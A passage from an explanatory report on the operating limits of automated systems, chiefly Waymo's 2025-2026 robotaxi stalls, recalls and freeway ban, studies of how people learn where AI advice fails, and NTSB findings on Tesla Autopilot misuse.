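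An aircraft on approach has even less room. At 140 knots on a normal three-degree path, it descends about 125 feet in ten seconds, so a pilot who gets the runway model's warning at 200 feet is at about 75 feet ten seconds later. The pilot can't stop the aircraft, so the safe choice is usually to climb away and try again.

### When conditions change suddenly

In rain, a car can become unsafe without anything around it moving differently. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* takes the example of a car following another on a motorway. German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres of half their speed in km/h, so 50 metres at 100 km/h. A simple model gives the distance that a car needs in order to avoid hitting the one in front if that car brakes hard:

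d = vt + v²/2b − v²/2b′

Here v is the speed of both cars, t is the following car's response time, b is its braking deceleration and b′ is the front car's. With a response time of one second and braking of 7 and 8 m/s² on a dry road, the following car needs about 35 metres, so a 50-metre gap is more than enough. If rain cuts the two braking figures to 4 and 6, it needs 60 metres, and the gap is 10 metres too short as soon as the road is wet.

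Fraunhofer proposes two tests for whether the car may drive on. The first is whether it could still avoid a crash if the car in front braked hard now. Here it could not, because it would need to brake at 4.5 m/s² and can brake at only 4. The second is how long the car will take to become safe again. If the front car holds its speed and the following car brakes at 1 m/s², the gap is sufficient after about 1.2 seconds. The manufacturer has to decide in advance how large a shortfall the car may tolerate, and for how long, before it must stop.

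Makers can also set the stated limit inside the competence region, just as the drone's module switches before the last recoverable moment. Suppose the runway model works down to 6 kilometres of visibility, visibility never falls faster than 2 kilometres a minute, and a handover takes 30 seconds. A limit of 7 kilometres would then be enough, and the stated limit of 10 adds a further 3 kilometres of margin. But this works only for conditions that change at a known maximum rate. A load falling off a lorry, one of the unplanned events that the United Nations regulation lists, has no such rate, so the system itself has to cope with it.

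### Stopping

A car without a driver has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, normally a stop where it is unlikely to cause a crash. Regulation 157 requires the car to stop wherever the risk is lowest under the circumstances, such as on the hard shoulder. A car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there. But if it can't reach a better place, it stops in its own lane, where other drivers may not expect a stationary car.

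In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition should exclude stops that fall below some minimum standard. The question affects how the industry classifies its cars. A level 4 system is supposed to reach safety without human help, whereas a level 3 system may rely on a person. Smith suggests that a robotaxi arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for remote advice when a human driver would not pause.

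On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and they waited in the road.

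San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Wang's figure is more plausible, since one car can stop several times and 1,500 cars would be about half of Waymo's national fleet.

SFCTA says that the stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo told the state regulator that this had happened in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one dispatcher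 spent 53 minutes on hold.

A shared fallback can work for each car alone and still fail when all the cars need it at once, so testing one car at a traffic light that has lost power would not reveal the problem. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. Suppose 70 operators serve 1,000 cars in one city and each request takes a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, about 17 requests arrive per minute and cars rarely wait. If a blackout makes each car ask after every five minutes of driving, the operators can keep only 350 cars moving. The other 650 are stopped at any given moment, and each stop lasts about nine minutes on average.

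The cars were also more cautious than they needed to be. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars, and the 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could handle most dark signals on their own. Other people bore much of the burden of that caution.

More operators would not help if the cars could not connect to them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be in the way after an earthquake, flood or fire. Smith adds that the cars blocked one another, so particular cars may have to be moved before others can be freed. Software that treats each car as independent is badly suited to coordinating those moves.

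Waymo has since changed its software so that it can alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, after which cars at dark signals don't need to request help. This addresses the cause of the December backlog, but cars have continued to stall for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, dozens got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November, several stalled when heavy rain flooded the streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

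The city's fire and emergency departments want to keep the cars away from such places to begin with. KQED reports that they asked Waymo to connect its software to their notices of areas to avoid, but the company would not commit to doing so at a hearing in March 2026. After the July gridlock, the mayor asked California for statewide standards on how autonomous vehicles operate during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

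## Narrowing and widening the domain after deployment

Makers often change a system's domain after deployment, either because the system has failed somewhere or because they want to offer it to more people. Waymo's robotaxis are a well-documented case. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the company and its regulators widened the cars' domain, narrowed it, widened it again and then narrowed it further.

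### Waymo's year

In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, approved a much larger area for Waymo. In the north it stretched from the San Francisco Bay Area to Sacramento, and in the south from beyond Los Angeles to San Diego. Waymo also opened freeway rides to the public that month. Its cars had already been driving on California's freeways for years, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). A year later, Waymo had freeway service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

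On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. Waymo reported the incident to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places where a faster road was more likely to be flooded. Four days later, it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles.

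In a recall, a manufacturer formally reports a safety defect to NHTSA and explains how it will fix the problem. No car had to go to a garage, because Waymo owns the whole fleet and had already applied the narrower domain to every car. But NHTSA's acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists the change only as an interim remedy and requires Waymo to file an amended report describing the final one.

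On 11 April, nine days before the flood, one car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone, and five cars did the same on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn about closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. A passenger in one of them told The Washington Times (2026) that the car began to struggle as it approached a point where the lanes merged.

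Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving from 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed how it tracks planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that has entered one.

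By October, cars were entering closed lanes again. Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). These presumably include the three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November (date from Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 who were holding back the traffic behind them, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. Also on 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (recall report, quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

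On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. It found that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", and a spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the latest incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions dating from May. The order became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had also stopped freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority. Its rides on city streets continue, and it still tests on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

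Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November and announced them the next day, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One covers the closed lanes. The other followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection until something briefly hid the officer from view. With a school-bus recall in December 2025, that made five in under a year:

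| Filed | Fault | Vehicles | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving past stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software |
| May 2026 | Entering floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Narrower domain |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Freeway pause, then new software |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeway pause |
| November 2026 | Not staying stopped for an officer's signals | 4,488 | New software |

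The vehicle counts total 19,705, mostly the same cars counted several times. The counts differ because the fleet grew and the recalls had different scopes. The June recall covered only fifth-generation cars able to use freeways, while each November recall appears to cover every driverless car the company has. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. At the end of November it was still working on a lasting remedy, and the DMV had given no date for a return to freeways.

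### Boundaries the car has to find for itself

Software can keep a car off freeways by tracking its position on a map and leaving freeways out of its routes, because freeways don't move. But a closed lane on a permitted freeway is also a boundary of the domain, and workers may close the lane at ten in the evening and reopen it at five in the morning. Without an accurate notice of the closure, the car has to recognise the boundary from cones, signs and parked trucks.

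The car's perception system then has to both guide the car within the domain and detect when the domain ends. If it doesn't recognise a row of cones as a closure, the car may drive into the closed lane without raising an alarm, because the alarm depends on recognising the same cones. A separate monitor helps only if it uses different information, such as the road authority's list of planned closures.

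Such lists can prevent many entries into closed lanes. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 freeway trips a night and one in 500 meets a closure, so the cars meet 20 closures a night. If they recognise 99% of them, a car enters a closed lane every five nights on average. To reduce that to one entry a year, the cars would have to recognise about 99.99%. If accurate notices instead let the company route its cars around nine closures in ten, the same 99% recognition rate would give one entry every 50 nights. This assumes that the remaining closures are no harder to recognise, but they may be, since a crew that has sent no notice may be working in a hurry after a crash.

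Notices are most useful for closures that the authorities have planned, like those in Phoenix. They are less useful when a crew starts early or moves its cones, and they don't help with a traffic break, where the closed stretch of road moves with the police car.

The car also has to act on a boundary once it recognises it. In April, the car detected the floodwater and drove in. Waymo said the May incidents happened because its cars failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, and these causes may have overlapped. Better perception would not have helped in the second case, because the driving software treated the closure as one consideration among several and gave another more weight.

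Waymo could instead make the closure an absolute limit, so that the car never passes between cones. But a car that mistakes a few stray cones for a closure might brake hard in fast traffic or stop in a traffic lane, and on a freeway this could be more dangerous than driving past them. An absolute limit is therefore safest where the car can detect the boundary reliably and has somewhere safe to stop.

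The entries also came in clusters. The 13 that Waymo listed for the spring fell on three dates, and three cars entered the closure near Burlingame. All the cars run much the same software, so a layout of cones that leads one into a closure will probably lead the next one in too. A human driver who takes a wrong turn into roadworks does little to make the next driver do the same. Unlike human drivers, though, a fleet can share a warning through its maps. If the first car to enter a closure, or the remote worker watching it, reports it at once, the company can close that stretch of road on every car's map before the second one arrives.

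### Narrowing as a first response

In the flood case, Waymo narrowed the domain on the day of the failure, but after the freeway entries of 18 May it took four weeks to begin installing new software. Removing roads from a map is quick because engineers only need to know roughly where the failure could happen again. They don't need to find out why the model failed, retrain it or check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

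Restrictions imposed this quickly are imprecise. Nobody has a live map of flooded roads, so the flood restriction excludes times and places where flooding is more likely. Many of the excluded roads will be dry, so the cars lose some trips they could have made safely. A road outside the restricted area may still flood, and a car there will have the same faulty response as before. Removing all freeways is also imprecise, since most freeway miles have no closures, but it keeps the cars out of closed freeway lanes.

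How well a narrower domain works also depends on what people do instead. A passenger who can't take the freeway in a Waymo may ride through city streets, where crashes are more frequent per mile, or take the freeway with a human driver. Either trip could be riskier for the passenger than the one the DMV has forbidden. But the ban protects road workers, who gain nothing from the ride and can't choose which cars drive past them. The DMV specifically cited zones where workers and their equipment were present.

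### The school buses

A system's competence region can also shrink while its domain stays the same. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars were programmed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method of predicting other road users' behavior. Some cars running it stopped for a school bus, then classified themselves as obstructing it and drove on while children might still be crossing.

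NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of what followed. The company dates the first known case to 22 September, soon after most of the fleet had received the software. It noticed an increase in such cases, found the cause in October and installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

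The violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. The update may have removed the cause Waymo had found but left others. The recall report describes only one pattern, in which the car stops or slows and then sets off again, but a car can also pass a bus because it never recognised the stop arm. The larger number of violations after the update doesn't prove that it made the cars worse, because that number covers a longer period and a growing fleet. To judge the update, NHTSA would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

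Here, an update to one part of the software changed how another part behaved, even though nobody had widened the domain and the streets and buses were the same as in July. A maker that reviews its evidence only when it adds a city or a type of road would miss this. Makers also have to repeat their old tests after each release, including tests of situations that the release was not supposed to affect.

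Narrowing the domain to avoid school buses is awkward because they travel on ordinary streets throughout a city, but they do keep to a timetable. In November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when buses collect children and take them home. This would have worked like the flood restriction, but based on the time of day instead of the weather. It would also have suspended the service during some of the busiest hours of the day.

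### Who approves a change

A maker can usually narrow a domain without permission, as Waymo did in April and May. Widening one may require permission, depending on where the system operates. Permission to drive on particular roads comes mostly from the states. NHTSA does not approve a car's domain in advance, but it can investigate and require a recall after a defect appears.

California asks a company to describe the domain in its permit application and to certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. To widen the domain, the company has to apply again, and the state's Public Utilities Commission separately authorises passenger service. The certification is easy to justify for a city boundary, because a car can check its position against a map. If the domain is limited to open lanes, the certification also depends on how well the cars recognise the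 cones that mark a closed lane.

The DMV's revised rules of 2026 require companies to move from testing with a driver to testing without one, and then to public service. A maker of ordinary cars must complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage before moving on. Even with no crashes in those miles, the 3/n rule would show only that the cars crash less than about six times per 100,000 miles. Waymo's fleet drives 50,000 miles in a little over two hours. The requirement can stop an obviously unready system, but it provides very little evidence of how a system handles rare events such as a freeway closure, which a test car might encounter only a few times in that distance.

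The rules also let the DMV limit where, when and how fast a company's cars may drive, without suspending its permit. The freeway order set such a limit. In 2023, by contrast, the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A restriction is less disruptive than a suspension, so a regulator may be willing to act sooner. It also lets the company keep earning income and running its fleet daily while it works on the problem.

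From July 2026, emergency officials in California can also change the domain by sending a company the outline of an area. Within two minutes, the company has to direct its cars to leave the area or stay out of it. Each car then doesn't have to perceive a boundary such as a street full of fire engines, because the company can put it on a map. This depends on an official having time to draw the outline, and it doesn't help with cars that have already stalled inside the area.

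Under the United Nations system, a regulation sets the outer limits for a type of system, and a national authority approves each model within them. For example, governments raised the top speed for automated lane keeping by amending Regulation 157, but this did not allow existing cars to go faster. A manufacturer that wanted the higher speed had to show an authority that its system met the additional requirements. A later software update that affects what the authority approved also has to go back to the authority. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations has also worked on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, under which the manufacturer describes its own system's domain and supports it with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

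The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers makers of medical devices a way to get changes approved before they make them. Congress wrote this arrangement, called a predetermined change control plan, into law in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The maker submits the plan along with the device. It has three parts:

- a description of the planned changes;
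- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the results it must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including their effects on one another.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

The FDA first authorised the retinal system IDx-DR for a single camera model. In a hypothetical plan to widen this domain, the maker might propose adding a second camera if the system met the original trial's accuracy goals with it. The maker would commit in advance to the number of patients, the clinics and the statistical test. If the results fell short, the second camera would stay outside the domain.

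Fixing the criteria in advance makes it harder for a maker to lower its standard after seeing disappointing results. But the plan covers only changes that the maker thought of and that stay within the device's intended use. Extending the system to children, for example, would normally need a new submission. The plan's rigor also depends on its protocol. If the test of the second camera included few patients with the disease, it could easily pass a system that misses too many of them, or fail a good one.

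### How fast to widen

Kalra and Groves made the best-known case for early deployment in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report for RAND. They compared allowing automated cars onto the roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across a wide range of assumptions about how fast the technology would spread and improve, the earlier start saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over 30 years.

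A simplified example shows why. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and automated cars could take over a tenth of the driving, which accounts for 4,000 of those deaths. Cars 10% safer than human drivers would save 400 lives a year, and cars 75% safer would save 3,000. If the safer cars are five years away, waiting for them means 2,000 deaths that the first cars would have prevented. If early use also supplies data that brings the safer cars forward by one year, early use saves another 2,600 lives.

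The second argument for a broader domain is that a company that stays out of difficult conditions collects no data from which its system could learn to handle them. Waymo's record partly supports this. Its cars drove on California's freeways for years before the company carried the public there, but the trouble with closures became clear only after the service opened. A larger fleet encounters more closures in a month than a few test cars do in years.

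A company can collect data on lane closures without letting the system drive alone. Waymo is still testing on freeways with a specialist in the car, who can take over before the car enters a closed lane. Paying a specialist for each car is expensive, which limits how many closures the company will encounter. Engineers can also build closures on a test track or in simulation and rearrange the cones much faster than road crews would, but they can only test layouts that somebody thought to include.

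The year's events also weaken the assumption that failures in service quickly lead to improvement. Waymo had data from 13 freeway entries by the end of May, changed its software in June and had at least eight more incidents in the autumn. A fix based on school bus data from the autumn of 2025 did not end the violations. The cars may still have improved, because they were driving more miles by then. But a policy of learning from failures has to allow for several failed attempts at each problem, while other people on the road bear some of the risk.

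Kalra and Groves's threshold is also hard to apply. By the reasoning in Kalra's earlier report with Paddock, it takes about 11 billion miles of driving to show from deaths alone that self-driving cars are 20% safer than people. Showing a 10% improvement would take roughly four times as many miles, which is more than 200 years of driving for Waymo's fleet at its recent pace. A regulator therefore could not tell from deaths whether a new system was 10% safer than people or 10% more dangerous. If it was 10% more dangerous, the early start in the example would cause 400 more deaths a year. Early failures may also turn the public against the technology. If they kept the better cars off the road for two years, 6,000 more people would die, which is more than the early start had saved.

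The argument about a 10% margin is largely out of date for Waymo on city streets, because its injury record there is far better than that. The dispute is now about whether to allow each additional driving condition. Waymo cites its overall safety figures to defend its service, but those figures come mostly from roads without closures. They are a good reason to keep the cars on city streets, but they give little support for returning them to freeways. The closed-lane incidents, likewise, are a poor reason to take the cars off city streets.

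Those who want evidence before each step therefore have the stronger case where a new condition brings a new kind of failure, provided the evidence can be collected in a reasonable time. Suppose a fleet averages one closed-lane incident every two weeks, and its maker says new software has cut the rate to a tenth. Confirming that claim with 95% confidence from ordinary service would take 60 weeks without an incident. Waymo returned to freeways nine days after it began installing the June update, so it must have relied mainly on other evidence.

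The DMV now wants Waymo to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has not published a figure for "reliably". If it accepted 300 varied test closures with no car entering any of them, that would support a failure rate below 1%. At that rate, the invented fleet with 20 closures a night could still have one entry every five nights. Supporting a rate of one entry a year would take about 22,000 such tests. Waymo could reduce the number of tests by routing its cars around every closure it knows about, or by returning first in daytime, when crews close fewer lanes.

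## What users know about the limits, and whether limits should be enforced

Waymo owns its cars and can take a freeway off all their maps at once. Most makers sell their systems, and a driver or doctor then decides from day to day where to use them. The maker can tell that person where the limits are, or build the product so that it will not run outside them. How far a maker can rely on telling users about the limits depends on how well people learn where a system fails.

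### Trust that follows the system's ability

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See describe trust as calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust it too much will misuse it, and those who trust it too little will leave a useful system switched off. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

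Trust can match a system's ability on average and still be wrong in nearly every case. Lee and See therefore also ask how specific trust is, meaning whether it differs between the system's functions and whether it changes from moment to moment as conditions change. A driver who considers a car "fairly reliable" everywhere may trust it too little on an empty motorway and too much at a junction. For a system with a restricted domain, calibrated trust has to mean relying on the system as far as it can handle the case at hand, which users can't learn from an accuracy figure.

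### Learning where a system fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people learn a system's error boundary, the line between cases it gets right and cases it gets wrong. Participants played an assembly-line game in which an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective. Players could accept the recommendation, earning 4 cents if Marvin was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button that gave the right answer but paid nothing. Which objects counted as defective was random, so players could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

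Suppose Marvin is right 80% of the time. A player who accepts everything earns an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object, the same as one who never accepts, so knowing only the 80% figure does not increase earnings. A player who knows that Marvin is wrong about small circles and right about everything else can accept everything else and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. The payoffs are those of Chow's rule with c = 0.2, except that the person abstains rather than the system.

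Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people for each version of the game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. On average, players' choices got closer to the best ones as they played, but learning can be slow even when the boundary is simple. One player saw objects with only three visible features, and Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and made most of her mistakes before round 45.

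Players scored higher when one combination, such as red squares, covered all of Marvin's errors than when there were two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features grew. Randomness also made the boundary harder to learn. In two versions, Marvin was wrong on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the error rule and never on others, and players still improved with practice. In another version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, and the share of players making the best choice stayed close to half.

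The payoffs may partly explain this last result. In cases the error rule did not cover, accepting earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average instead of 4. About one acceptance in seven cost the player 16 cents, so even players who had found the right rule would often have had reason to doubt it.

Real boundaries can be much noisier. The runway model erred almost as often inside its stated approach path as outside it, so a pilot could hardly have learned that boundary from experience. The players also found out after every round whether they had chosen well, which most users don't. A driver whose car fails to recognise crossing traffic may not find out until a truck crosses. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players, to exclude people who weren't trying, so their results may overstate how well people learn.

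Bansal and colleagues conclude in a 2019 paper that makers should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate model if people can predict its errors more easily. In another paper from that year, they found that updating to a more accurate model can make the person and the system perform worse together if the new model errs where the person had learned to trust the old one.

The game's payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose the old Marvin is wrong on all small circles, which make up 20% of the objects, and the player has learned this. An update fixes these errors but introduces new ones on large triangles, which make up 10%.

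| | Marvin's accuracy | Player's average earnings per object |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 3.2 cents |
| After it, with the player's old habits | 90% | 1.2 cents |
| After the player learns the new boundary | 90% | 3.6 cents |

The player keeps overriding correct advice about circles and starts accepting wrong advice about triangles. A developer can check for this before release by testing the new model on the cases the old model got right. Here, the new model gets 70 of those 80 cases right.

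More recent work has not settled how far these results apply to real jobs. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors conference paper, finds little earlier research comparing different patterns of AI error. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* calls calibration a central challenge when people work with AI agents under time pressure and use several sources at once. Those conditions are harder than the game's because a person short of time has less chance to notice where the AI makes errors.

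Developers could also spare users some of the trial and error. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that they tell users about weak spots found in testing, using short statements of how the system performs on particular groups of cases. "Misses more runways in the hour after sunrise" would be more useful to a pilot than an overall error rate. This helps only if the developers have found the weak spot and the user remembers it when it applies.

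### What drivers believe

Partial automation in cars is a large natural test of whether users understand stated limits. These "level 2" systems steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road at all times and be ready to take over. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 owners who regularly used one of three such systems. In the survey, 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

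With about 200 owners of each system, the gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce, but the gap between either of them and ProPILOT is far larger. IIHS suggests that design and marketing contributed. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song. The owners also differed in age and sex, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the product. Drivers may not do everything they say they are comfortable doing, although regular users of the systems did say that they were more likely to eat or text with the automation on.

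Super Cruise used a camera to check whether drivers were looking at the road, yet its owners were the most likely to be comfortable treating it as self-driving. Making drivers pay attention evidently doesn't ensure that they understand why they need to.

### Product names

IIHS also thinks the name Autopilot, which recalls airliner equipment, implies more than Tesla's system can do, while "Assist" in ProPILOT Assist suggests help for a driver. But "Super Cruise" doesn't obviously imply that the car can drive itself, so names can't explain the whole pattern.

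In November 2023, California's DMV filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences over names such as "Autopilot", according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. After a five-day hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge found that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" broke state law. Electrek (2026) quotes the ruling as placing the name in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending both licences for 30 days.

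In December 2025, the DMV put the suspensions on hold and gave Tesla a way to avoid them. Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) reports that the company could confirm either that it had stopped using the name "Autopilot" for driver assistance or that its cars could operate without a human actively watching. Tesla chose the first option, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (February 2026) reports that the company no longer used "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. Tesla had already changed its use of "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise.

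Tesla objected that "not one single customer came forward" to complain. This is weak evidence that nobody was misled, because an owner who overestimates the system has no reason to complain until it fails. Nobody in the case had to measure how much the name itself changes the way people drive, which would require giving similar drivers the same system under different names. The new marketing may do little for existing owners. By the end of 2023, Tesla had built about two million cars with Autopilot for the American market.

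### The recommendation to enforce

Some measures fall between stating a limit and enforcing it, such as a warning on the screen. Tesla mostly just stated the limits on where drivers could use Autopilot.

In May 2016, Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla drove under a truck turning across the highway. Autopilot was on, and neither it nor Brown braked. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on the crash in 2017. Tesla had told drivers in the owner's manual to use the steering function only on limited-access highways, which traffic can join only by ramps. Autopilot could not reliably detect crossing traffic. Yet the software let drivers switch Autopilot on wherever it detected adequate lane markings, even though the car used GPS and map data to determine what kind of road it was on.

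The NTSB concluded that drivers would remain at risk of misusing level 2 driving systems unless the systems restricted their own use to the conditions they were designed for. It recommended that six carmakers add safeguards to do this, and that NHTSA find a way to verify the safeguards. IIHS had already argued that automation "should self-enforce" its operating domain instead of relying on users to do so.

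Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo replied with the steps they were taking, and the NTSB rated their responses acceptable. Tesla told the press that it would evaluate the recommendations and continue to be "extremely clear" with customers that drivers must stay attentive (Fortune, 2017). But it had not formally answered this recommendation when the NTSB reviewed the matter in 2020, and the board then rated its response unacceptable. NHTSA said it had no plans to verify safeguards in advance and would act if it found a defect.

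A very similar crash happened in March 2019. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how a Tesla near Delray Beach, Florida, drove under a truck crossing the highway from a farm's driveway. The highway had 34 side roads and driveways joining it within five miles. The driver had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At 69 mph, it would have given its first warning only after about 25 seconds. The NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the car's driver for relying too much on the automation, and said Tesla had contributed by not limiting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for.

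### Should the driver decide?

Tesla told the NTSB that domain limits do not apply to a level 2 system "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". The company considers Autopilot safe on both divided and undivided roads if the driver stays attentive and ready to take control.

There is something to be said for this. A driver can see things that no map records, and a quiet highway with one farm track may be easier for the system than a crowded freeway. Road type is also a crude guide to competence. The NTSB cites tests of four cars by the American Automobile Association in 2018, in which level 2 systems did best on open freeways but had trouble in moderate traffic, and most could not stay in their lane on freeway curves. The four Autopilot crashes that the NTSB had investigated by 2020 also divide evenly:

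| Crash | Road | Within the road types Tesla specified? |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, May 2016 | Highway with cross traffic | No |
| Culver City, January 2018 | Freeway | Yes |
| Mountain View, March 2018 | Freeway with worn lane markings | Yes |
| Delray Beach, March 2019 | Highway with cross traffic | No |

Enforcing the limit on road type would have kept Autopilot off in the two Florida crashes, but not in the two California crashes. In Culver City, a car hit a parked fire engine. In Mountain View, another car steered out of its lane towards a concrete divider while its driver was probably playing a game on his phone.

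However, Tesla's argument depends on drivers being attentive, and crash reports suggest that many were not. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) examined 956 reported crashes. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In another 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, such as on wet roads, which was outside Tesla's recommendations. In the other 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the steering function.

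NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and attributed the gap to weak checks on drivers and a system that was easy to switch on and did much of the driving. These counts show that many drivers failed to meet the condition that Tesla's argument depends on. NHTSA did not compare the counts with miles driven, so they don't show whether people crash more often per mile with Autopilot than without it.

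The driver at Delray Beach doesn't seem to have been generally careless. He had researched Teslas for years before buying one, he drove that road to work every day, and his wife said he was vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car. The NTSB cites decades of research finding that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails.

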